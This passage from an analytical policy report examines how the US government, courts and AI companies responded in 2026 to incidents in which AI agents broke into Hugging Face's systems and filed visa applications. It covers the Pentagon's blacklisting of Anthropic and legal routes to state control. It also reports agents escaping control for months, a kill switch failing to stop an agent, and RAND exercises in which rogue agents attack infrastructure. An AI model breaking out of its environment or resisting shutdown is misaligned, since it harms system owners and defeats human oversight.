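Two other measures were not responses to the attack, though a simple comparison of government policy in June and August would count them as such. Illinois's AI law dates from July 6, five days before the attack. The federal government launched the Gold Eagle Initiative, a cybersecurity clearinghouse that the June order had called for, on July 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Initiative implementing AI cybersecurity clearinghouse rules under Executive Order*. The attack had ended the day before, but Hugging Face had not yet disclosed it.

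### The accord of September 29

Governments first raised the incidents in diplomacy. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in September and agreed that safety measures were necessary, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz. On September 25, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents.

Four days later, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They made four promises:

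- to set up strong internal controls that monitor what their models can do
- to form internal teams for this work
- to work with independent outside auditors
- to create an independent committee to oversee the teams

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it was voluntary and had no apparent legal force. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

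Reports conflict on what the White House planned next. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that it was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Trump had ruled out federal regulation, although some industry leaders had recently asked for it. El Cronista's account fits later events better, because by early December the administration had met the companies again and still treated the accord as voluntary.

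American nuclear utilities also promised to police themselves after Three Mile Island, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a badly run plant. The accord has no such regulator. An auditor who finds a serious problem at a laboratory can tell the company, which then decides what to do.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump created a task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

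Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief Trump put in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, had said on September 30 that super intelligence was "a national security issue", but he concluded from this that the country should not pause while others went ahead. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he argued existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with harm from AI. The Force's charter also warns against overregulation.

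Clayton compared his approach to aviation, where the government had promoted both flying and safety. The comparison fits in that aviation grew under strict rules, but aviation's regulator can ground an aircraft. Trump gave the Force no comparable power over a model and no clear role in enforcing the accord.

The Force took a harder line five days after its creation. On October 9, the day Anthropic told it about the visa applications and other incidents, its leaders announced that AI companies must immediately report incidents and repair the harm, calling this "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the announcement as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. Curi and colleagues point out that the Force did not explain how it would enforce the demand or what penalties a company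 might face.

The Force's members have other ways to pressure a company. Ferguson's commission can investigate and sue, and the Pentagon, which was already in a dispute with Anthropic, is a large customer. A company might therefore comply even if it doubted the Force could legally require it to.

The visa applications did much less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, yet they led to a firmer demand. Possible reasons are that they involved the government's own systems and that there was no Force in July to make such a demand. The leaders said the disclosure showed "precisely why" Trump had established the Force, but he had announced plans for one in September, before they knew of the visa applications. Earlier incidents may have influenced him, but this one can at most have given the Force its first chance to act.

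The Force formally adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day review that should end in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks in three areas:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other uses that can be either peaceful or harmful
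- control of models and accountability for them

Attendees at the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. If companies report honestly, the government will have a nearly complete register of incidents, which the public lacks. The system would also give a Pentagon official regular information about what goes wrong inside private laboratories.

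### The Justice Department and the December deadlines

On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which it had set up in a memorandum of October 13. The National Law Review lists its six functions:

- organize the department's criminal and civil cases that involve AI
- prevent its offices from getting in each other's way
- recommend priorities for enforcement
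- represent the department in dealings with the Super Intelligence Force
- take over the work of an earlier AI task force and coordinate civil lawsuits
- write guidance on prosecutions and advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation"

The task force's main targets are foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. A laboratory accident does not fit these categories well. The Super Intelligence Force had called the visa applications "fraudulent", but fraud normally requires intent to deceive, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic had that intent.

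If the new body asks, federal prosecutors must notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges, which the National Law Review expects to cause delay. The earlier task force was announced in January 2026, before the incidents, so it was not a response to them. Its job was to challenge state AI laws in court, which would remove restrictions.

The Super Intelligence Force met the six companies that had signed the accord on December 3, and they set dates for keeping some of their promises.

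| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors |
| December 31, 2026 | Publish a process for internal controls |
| December 31, 2026 | Draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for the internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Hold the first meetings of the independent board committees |

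The controls are meant to monitor the models' alignment in critical areas and stop them from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". This is the clearest link between the summer's incidents and the accord's later terms.

The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) calls these firm deadlines, but some of the White House's wording was softer. It said each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The News International also notes that the accord is unclear about what happens to a company that doesn't comply. Such a company seems to risk only embarrassment, unless the government uses some other power against it.

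The meeting also covered recent discoveries by companies that had raised fears about the safety of older encryption. The White House and the companies both said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but these fears may have made officials more eager to set deadlines, so the deadlines should not be attributed entirely to runaway agents.

### Congress, Australia and Europe

The FTC and members of Congress opened inquiries into the companies. Australia held a hearing, and European authorities asked for information. These steps take up a company's time and can uncover facts it would rather keep quiet, but they don't limit what it may build. An investigation that coincides with an accident also may not be a response to it, especially when the companies already had critics in government.

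The Congress elected in November takes office on January 3, 2027, about six weeks before the Force's review is due to end. Clayton has said the Force will consider what Congress could do, and he has pointed to the way financial regulators developed risk models with banks. The Justice Department's task force will also advise on bills. But a federal law would need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. Trump opposes regulation, so a strict bill would need the two-thirds majority unless an event changed his mind.

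### Restriction, state control or neither

| Date | Measure | Response to the incidents? | Restriction | State control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Order on early government access to models | No | Slight delay, voluntary at least in name | No |
| July 14 | Gold Eagle Initiative | No | No | No |
| September 25 | US–China channel | Perhaps in part | No | No |
| September 29 | White House accord | Probably in part | No, voluntary | No |
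| October 4 | Super Intelligence Force | Probably in part | No | No |
| October 9 | Demand to report and repair | Yes | Slight, if the Force can enforce it | No |
| November 5 | Justice Department task force | Unclear | No | No |
| December 3 | Deadlines under the accord | In part | No, voluntary | No |
| Various | Inquiries, hearing and requests for information | Some of them | No | No |

The reporting demand counts as a restriction because it raises the cost of running a laboratory. It's a very small one compared with the NRC's demands after Three Mile Island.

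By early December, none of the measures gave officials the power to direct the laboratories' work, which state control would require. Writers who expect soft nationalization could reasonably point to the combination of early access to models, incident reports to a Pentagon official and an intelligence chief in overall charge, but these only let the government see more of what the laboratories do.

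### The companies' own pauses

The companies did more to interrupt AI development in these months than the US government did. They paused some of their work, although the government's measures did not require it and Clayton had publicly rejected a pause.

Only a government can impose a restriction as defined here, so a company's own pause doesn't count. A pause also falls well short of stagnation unless it lasts. The nearest precedent is Railtrack, which slowed trains on its network after the Hatfield crash because it didn't know which other rails were cracked. A laboratory that finds its agents have been breaking out for two months similarly can't be sure what else they have done.

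Unlike Railtrack, which had a monopoly, a frontier laboratory that pauses may lose customers and researchers to rivals, so it has a reason to resume early. It can also end the pause without anyone's permission. A regulator could hold all the laboratories to the same pause, but it would have to decide when each was safe enough to continue, and the incidents suggest that even the laboratories found this hard to judge.

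Investigators were already asking questions when the companies paused, so fear of the government may have contributed to the pauses, as it did to Railtrack's caution. If so, part of the effect of government action would appear in the companies' decisions rather than in any rule.

### What a nearly harmless accident can prove

Because these incidents did little harm, we can't safely conclude from them that a serious AI accident would also lead to little more than voluntary promises. The lack of deaths alone doesn't explain why, since nobody died at Three Mile Island either, and the NRC still paused licensing and imposed expensive new rules.

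Three Mile Island made people fear for their own safety, whereas few people are likely to have changed their plans because an agent entered Hugging Face's systems or submitted an incomplete visa form. The NRC also already had the power to hold up every plant in the country. In 2026 no American agency had similar power over AI models, and the president opposed creating one.

At least three explanations therefore fit the mild response. The harm was small, no regulator was ready to act, and the administration wanted AI development to continue. A deadlier accident would remove the first explanation and might weaken the administration's support for continued development. It would not immediately produce a regulator ready to act, so even a frightened government might have to begin with powers it already had for other purposes.

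The episode provides even less evidence about state control. None of the laboratories faced a bill in 2026 like the ones that ruined TEPCO and Railtrack, and no essential service was about to stop. Nobody had to decide who would compensate thousands of victims, or whether the state should get shares in return for paying.

It's also early, since the December meeting was only five months after the Hugging Face attack. Ukraine's moratorium on new reactors came four years after Chernobyl, and the treaty that ended most atmospheric nuclear tests came nine years after Castle Bravo. Some of the weak measures could become stronger, particularly if the Force's review recommends a law or companies ignore the deadlines.

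## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the legal means of taking control

None of the US government's responses to the AI incidents let it direct the laboratories' work, but the Pentagon had threatened to do so in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. The threat arose from a contract dispute with Anthropic, not an accident. It therefore shows what a government might attempt without an accident, which helps in judging how much difference one would make.

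### Two forbidden uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts that both sides accept. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

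That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law was written without foreseeing what AI makes possible. The Pentagon objected to giving a supplier a veto over lawful military decisions. This is a reasonable concern, since voters can hold a president responsible for a war but not a software company. But Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so it could have avoided the veto by buying elsewhere.

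On February 24, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other because one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable.

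### The blacklisting

Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for unrelated work. Within days the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate procurement laws.

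Officials did not behave as if they feared the company. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who later joined the Super Intelligence Force, wrote the memo that justified the designation and called Anthropic a "hostile party", but the day after the designation he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the military also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

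The two limits alone don't seem to explain the severity of the response either. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also forbid mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI's wording may leave the Pentagon more freedom, and in an internal memo Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". The severity may have had more to do with who interprets the limits, or with Anthropic's public criticism.

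### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the two procurement laws must be filed in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures that month and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and exceeded their authority under the law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Under her ruling, the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not organize a boycott of Anthropic.

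The Pentagon's explanation changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., which handled the other designation, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does,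 not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

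The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, while other agencies can still use it. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) wrote that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

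The majority in the September ruling read the word "manipulate" in the law to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. If the ruling stands, a laboratory that responded to an accident by building tighter limits into its models might give the Pentagon grounds to exclude it.

The government threatened state control in this dispute but settled for blacklisting Anthropic. It did not try to stop the company from developing AI. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.

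### What existing powers allow

The **Defense Production Act** of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use, lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other customers' orders. The act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, so after an accident officials could probably order a laboratory to help find and close the security holes its agents had used, or order a cloud company to reserve computers for the investigators.

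It is less certain that the government could make a laboratory change its product. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were such terms, and the Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract. No court has decided the question, because Hegseth never issued the order.

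The act is better suited to getting things made than to stopping them. When officials allocate scarce resources, they can tell a company to refrain from something, so they might try to divert a laboratory's computers from a training run. But a court could well object to using a supply law as a safety regulation. The act also protects companies from liability for what they do to comply with an order, so a laboratory facing lawsuits after an accident might welcome one.

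A 1977 law gives the president **emergency economic powers** over threats that come largely from abroad. Once he declares an emergency, he can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. He could use these powers if a foreign government had stolen a model or if a laboratory's customers abroad were misusing one. A misaligned system that caused damage from an American data centre would fit the law badly. The law also lets the president freeze property, but he can confiscate it only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners involved in them.

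**Export controls** can stop a laboratory from sending a model's weights abroad without a licence. The Biden administration wrote such a rule for the most powerful closed models in January 2025, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, so a strict rule could disrupt a laboratory's work at home, though it could continue with the staff it was still allowed to use. The controls generally do not apply to weights already published.

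Officials can normally classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. They could require security clearances for a joint military project, but they could not simply declare a company's own research secret. Nuclear weapons are an exception because Congress passed a law that covers secrets about them, no matter who discovers them.

**Procurement conditions** let the government specify what it buys, but the Anthropic dispute shows that a laboratory can refuse the contract. Anthropic told the California court that the government's full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. That loss would have been serious, but Anthropic had enough other customers to survive it. The government would have more leverage over a laboratory that depended on military sales.

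**Buying a laboratory** would give the government the fullest control, but would require willing sellers and a great deal of money from Congress. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, and the market valued it at more than $1 trillion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. By comparison, Japan paid about $12.5 billion for a majority stake in TEPCO. A serious accident would lower a laboratory's price, and if the damages bankrupted it, the state might gain control through insolvency, as Britain did with Railtrack.

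| Power | Could it stop a laboratory's work? | Could it direct the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Doubtful, perhaps by diverting computers | Yes, for services the company already supplies |
| Emergency economic powers | Only dealings with a foreign connection | Hardly |
| Export controls | Foreign sales, and access by foreign staff | No |
| Classification | Only publication and access, on government-linked projects | No |
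| Procurement conditions | No | Only if the company accepts the contract |
| Majority purchase | Yes | Yes |
| Seizure with compensation | Yes, if Congress has authorized it | Yes, if Congress has authorized it |

None of the powers available at short notice gives the government general authority to halt AI development. A court might order a company to stop a particular dangerous practice. Broadband Breakfast reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 over its testing practices, but a lawsuit like that usually takes months or years. Congress would have to pass a new law to impose a general halt or to create a monopoly like the one it gave the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946.

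### The steel mills in 1952

The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation, usually the market price, when it takes private property for public use. Even if the government pays, the president needs legal authority to take the property.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared a shortage of weapons and ordered Charles Sawyer, his commerce secretary, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running the mills for the government. Truman cited no specific law and relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief.

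The Supreme Court ruled against him on June 2, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president could take the mills only with authority from Congress or the Constitution, and that he had neither. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence since. He thought presidential power was strongest when Congress had authorized an action, uncertain when Congress was silent, and weakest when the action went against what Congress wanted. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

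A president who seized a laboratory after an accident would face the same objection. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. A section of the 1948 Selective Service Act still lets the president take over a plant that refuses an order for "articles or materials" for the armed forces. Congress wrote that section with factories in mind, and it's doubtful that it covers a laboratory.

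But Truman held the steel mills for most of eight weeks before he lost in court. In that time a government could copy a laboratory's model weights and learn a good deal about how its systems work. A court could not easily undo this by ordering the building returned, so an illegal seizure could still achieve much of its purpose.

The steel case is less useful to a company when the government is only refusing to buy from it. Anthropic cited the case against Trump's order to federal agencies. Judge Lin ruled for the company on other arguments but rejected this one, finding that Anthropic had not shown that the president lacked the authority to tell agencies to stop using a product.

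### Soft nationalization

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted that the US government would gain control of frontier AI through soft nationalization, adding one power at a time as its concerns about national security grew. Part of their argument was that a takeover would be hard to carry out, because the industry had attracted more than $1 trillion in private funding and employed tens of thousands of people, and several laboratories were parts of very large companies. A takeover might also destroy the competition that had put the United States ahead. If officials could get what they wanted with lesser measures, they would take ownership only as a last resort.

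Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen groups of measures, each arranged from mild to severe. Oversight could range from access to a laboratory's data to permanent government staff inside it. Limits on development could start with reports on large training runs, then extend to licences and, in extreme cases, a ban. They also thought the government would avoid slowing American research unless China agreed to slow its own.

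One reader objected that the model treats AI as a normal technology. The reader argued that if officials came to believe superintelligence could decide the fate of civilization, they would overcome the legal and economic obstacles to full or nearly full nationalization. Cheng and Katzke's side replied that ownership and control are different, and that a government able to direct the uses that matter for security would gain little from also owning the company.

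The dispute with Anthropic gives the objection some support. The Pentagon had a contract, a large budget and Claude on its own systems, yet it could not get the terms it wanted. An owner could have changed the terms or replaced the chief executive. An owner also decides what a laboratory trains next, which is hard to specify in a contract when nobody knows what will work. But a state that owned the laboratory would probably have to answer for its next accident.

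Events since 2024 fit the model's general direction better than its sequence, and government control has not simply accumulated. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that soft nationalization is already under way. It describes a process in which the government first gains visibility into the laboratories, then requires its permission for some releases, and then integrates the laboratories into classified work. The June 2026 order on early access to models belongs to the first stage. But the Pentagon had already turned to compulsion in February, and then pushed Anthropic away. Two courts reviewed the Pentagon's actions, and one struck down much of what it had done.

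State ownership may not be the last step, either. The Cairo Review reports that in early June Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading laboratories, and that his administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A minority stake is much cheaper than a takeover, and a laboratory might accept one in return for contracts or electricity. The stake would also give the government a financial reason not to restrict the company.

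### Claude Fable 5

The closest the government came to stopping a model in 2026 also happened without a serious accident. In June, Anthropic temporarily restricted access to Claude Fable 5, the public version of its most capable model, at the government's direction. Officials believed someone had found a jailbreak for it. According to The Cairo Review, public reporting suggested that Amazon Web Services, which hosts Anthropic's models, had alerted officials. Anthropic said that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions, and that the government had given it no evidence or details.

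This was a restriction because it limited a product that its developer considered ready for release. It was also state control if Anthropic could not have refused, but that is unclear. The Cairo Review describes White House officials, intelligence agencies and companies improvising a decision without settled rules about who had the authority to make it.

The episode somewhat weakens the idea that officials could not act quickly after an accident because they lack a regulator, since they restricted a frontier model over a reported weakness. But Anthropic complied, and the measure was temporary and applied to one model from one company. A laboratory that believed officials were wrong about a much larger product might go to court, as Anthropic did over the blacklisting.

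### Running a laboratory by order

Even a government with a clear legal right to direct a laboratory would need people to do the work. The Defense Production Act's priority powers expressly exclude employment contracts, so an order can bind a company without preventing its researchers from resigning. They might well do so, given that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' rival, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. We can't infer from this how many would leave after an accident, when some might feel a duty to stay and help. A government could pay well, but money is a weaker inducement for people who are already rich or who object to the work.

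China has the same difficulty, even though its government has much greater power over companies. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalized Chinese laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to computers. The government therefore has a reason to steer private laboratories rather than take them over.

How a model is distributed also limits what a government order can do. A laboratory can cut off customers who reach its models through its own servers, and a few cloud companies could help enforce a halt, but the laboratory cannot recall a copy delivered to someone else's systems. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found, for example, that Anthropic could not alter or shut down Claude on the Pentagon's networks. Openly released weights are even harder to recall, because anyone may have downloaded them. Seizing the laboratory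 would secure its newest model and future work but leave those copies running.

The government has some experts of its own. The National Security Agency runs the voluntary tests under the June order, and the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model before military use. But testing a model is much easier than building one, and the government has no laboratory that trains frontier models. Michael's mistaken claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation may be a sign of this weakness, although Judge Lin thought the official reasons were a pretext. In an emergency, officials could shut down a data centre on their own, but they would depend on the laboratory's staff to continue its work safely and to explain what had gone wrong, much as Britain depended on its Atomic Energy Authority after the Windscale fire.

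## What crisis exercises and analysts expect after a harmful AI accident

No misaligned AI system has yet caused a disaster, so researchers have asked officials and experts to act one out. RAND, a research organization that has long advised the US government, has run several such exercises. The exercises show what experienced people think of first and what they find they lack, but they can't predict what a government will decide.

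### Rogue agents in Los Angeles

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months starting in the spring of 2025. In each two-hour run, participants played the president's senior national security advisers. RAND set the scenario 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present.

In the first half, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through the world's computer systems and started taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

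| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior US officials, current or former | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Other US government staff, current or former | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of them played in the last run. The first three runs therefore mostly show how policy analysts think officials should respond.

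What the players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

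The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess could be very damaging. Players in every run of the exercise wanted a private channel to Beijing set up in advance. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced in September 2026 might serve this purpose.

Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Once the players knew about the agents, every group wanted to strike back, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics.

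The players found that the government couldn't quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model or trace its owner, and had no good way to shut down some machines without shutting down all of them. The players also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. In one run, they pointed out that they might not be able to trust their own telephones.

Smith and colleagues don't record any group discussing whether to halt AI development or take over a laboratory. The shutdowns they describe are of machines, infrastructure and infected data centres. They mention laboratories only as possible partners, because most people with the necessary skills work there. In every run, some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI, and wanted plans for developing it quickly during an attack.

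A real government might still act against the laboratories once the immediate danger had passed. RAND's summary of the scenario doesn't name a company that had built the agents, so the players may have had no laboratory to punish or seize. They were also responding to an emergency and discussing options that the organizers had prepared. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the Kemeny Commission had almost seven months to consider whether to recommend a moratorium.

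### When the state has backed the developer

A later set of exercises gave the players an obvious culprit. RAND's European branch designed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. At each, 15 to 20 officials played the members of a national cabinet.

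In this scenario, criminals use a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The state has publicly supported and funded the company that built it. In the first half, the players can pressure the company. In the second half, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which anyone can download and run. Restricting FlowGPT would then do little to stop the attacks.

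The model did what the criminals asked, so this was misuse rather than misalignment, but the politics could be similar after a misalignment accident. Acting against the company meant admitting a government mistake and turning against a national asset. The officials also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they had to rely on the developer's account of the risks.

State support could therefore make restriction less likely, as it probably did when Parliament exempted Britain's Atomic Energy Authority from licensing after the Windscale fire. But public money also gives a government leverage, and Shamir and colleagues suggest using funding and procurement to get more information from developers. An independent regulator can also restrict a state-backed company, as one did with TEPCO. The officials in the exercises, however, had no regulator that could test the model independently.

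The players spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, and they wanted to agree in advance on what would count as one. A government without such a threshold might respond slowly to a series of moderate incidents, even if the total damage was large. But the players also saw the crisis as a chance to get money and political support for better preparation. So an accident can lead to new institutions without leading to either restriction or state control.

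### What the companies are preparing for

AI companies have been running their own exercises. In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe (reprinted in Ya Libnan, *AI companies plot “the day after”*, 2026). They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

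Much of the planning concerned Congress. Executives believed regulation had no chance of passing yet, but they wanted to influence the bills lawmakers would turn to after a disaster. The report appeared before the November elections, and the planners assumed that Democrats would gain ground and then move quickly to shut AI down. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* adds that they expected such a move to face serious obstacles.

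The proposals Axios mentioned were all restrictions, including a pause in advanced AI development, a ban on superintelligence and a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced systems. The kill switch had some support from both parties and from the industry, but experts doubted that anyone could turn off every AI system. Tom's Hardware mentioned a start-up that had to pause testing after its kill switch failed to stop an agent.

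One Democratic aide told Axios that Washington could set aside party differences in a real crisis, citing COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis. In 2008 the government rescued banks and took a stake of almost 80 percent in the insurer AIG, which it sold over the following years. During the pandemic it paid companies to develop vaccines and directed scarce supplies. Neither response is a good precedent for a ban. If these are the models for bipartisan action, a frightened Congress might be at least as ready to finance and direct AI laboratories as to close them.

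The companies' expectations deserve attention because the companies know their systems and have a lot to lose. But the evidence for these expectations comes from an unknown number of anonymous insiders rather than a survey, and companies have an interest in convincing lawmakers that a shutdown would be impractical.

### Public distrust and a visible culprit

AI has less public support to lose than nuclear power had before the Three Mile Island accident. Two years before that accident, most Americans wanted more nuclear plants. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reported in March that only 26 percent of the 1,000 voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI positively. Several chief executives privately feared that public hostility could produce a "ban AI" movement before the 2028 election.

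Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'* describes a June survey by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 63 percent of Americans said they would rather ban AI than leave it unregulated. The question offered only those two extremes, so the result doesn't show that most people want a ban. Nearly 80 percent preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, which suggests that rules short of a ban would be popular.

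Public opinion also doesn't reliably predict what a government will do. France kept building reactors after Chernobyl though most of its people opposed it. Even so, politicians who want to restrict AI after an accident would have less persuading to do than opponents of nuclear power did in 1979.

A handful of companies build the most capable models, and their leaders are well known, so there would be someone to blame after an accident. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) warns that a single large disaster in cybersecurity, infrastructure or biotechnology could destroy public trust and stall innovation. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* reports that industry leaders share this concern.

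People may not agree on what caused an AI disaster. Axios described an attack on South Korean financial companies by a hacker from China, who allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal customers' data and asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* summarized the same report but described the attackers as "rogue AI agents". The first account leads people to demand better policing and the second leads them to demand control over AI, and an ordinary reader can't easily tell which account is right.

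Some researchers who want to halt work on superintelligence have listed eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective limits. It must happen, and early enough for a response. People must feel its effects, and those effects must be sudden and surprising. People must connect the event with AI, and it must turn them against AI instead of making them want more of it. Someone must also have a workable policy ready. The researchers think it quite plausible that no event will meet all of these conditions.

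A list like this makes success look difficult almost automatically. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all eight would hold is

$$0.8^8 \approx 0.17$$

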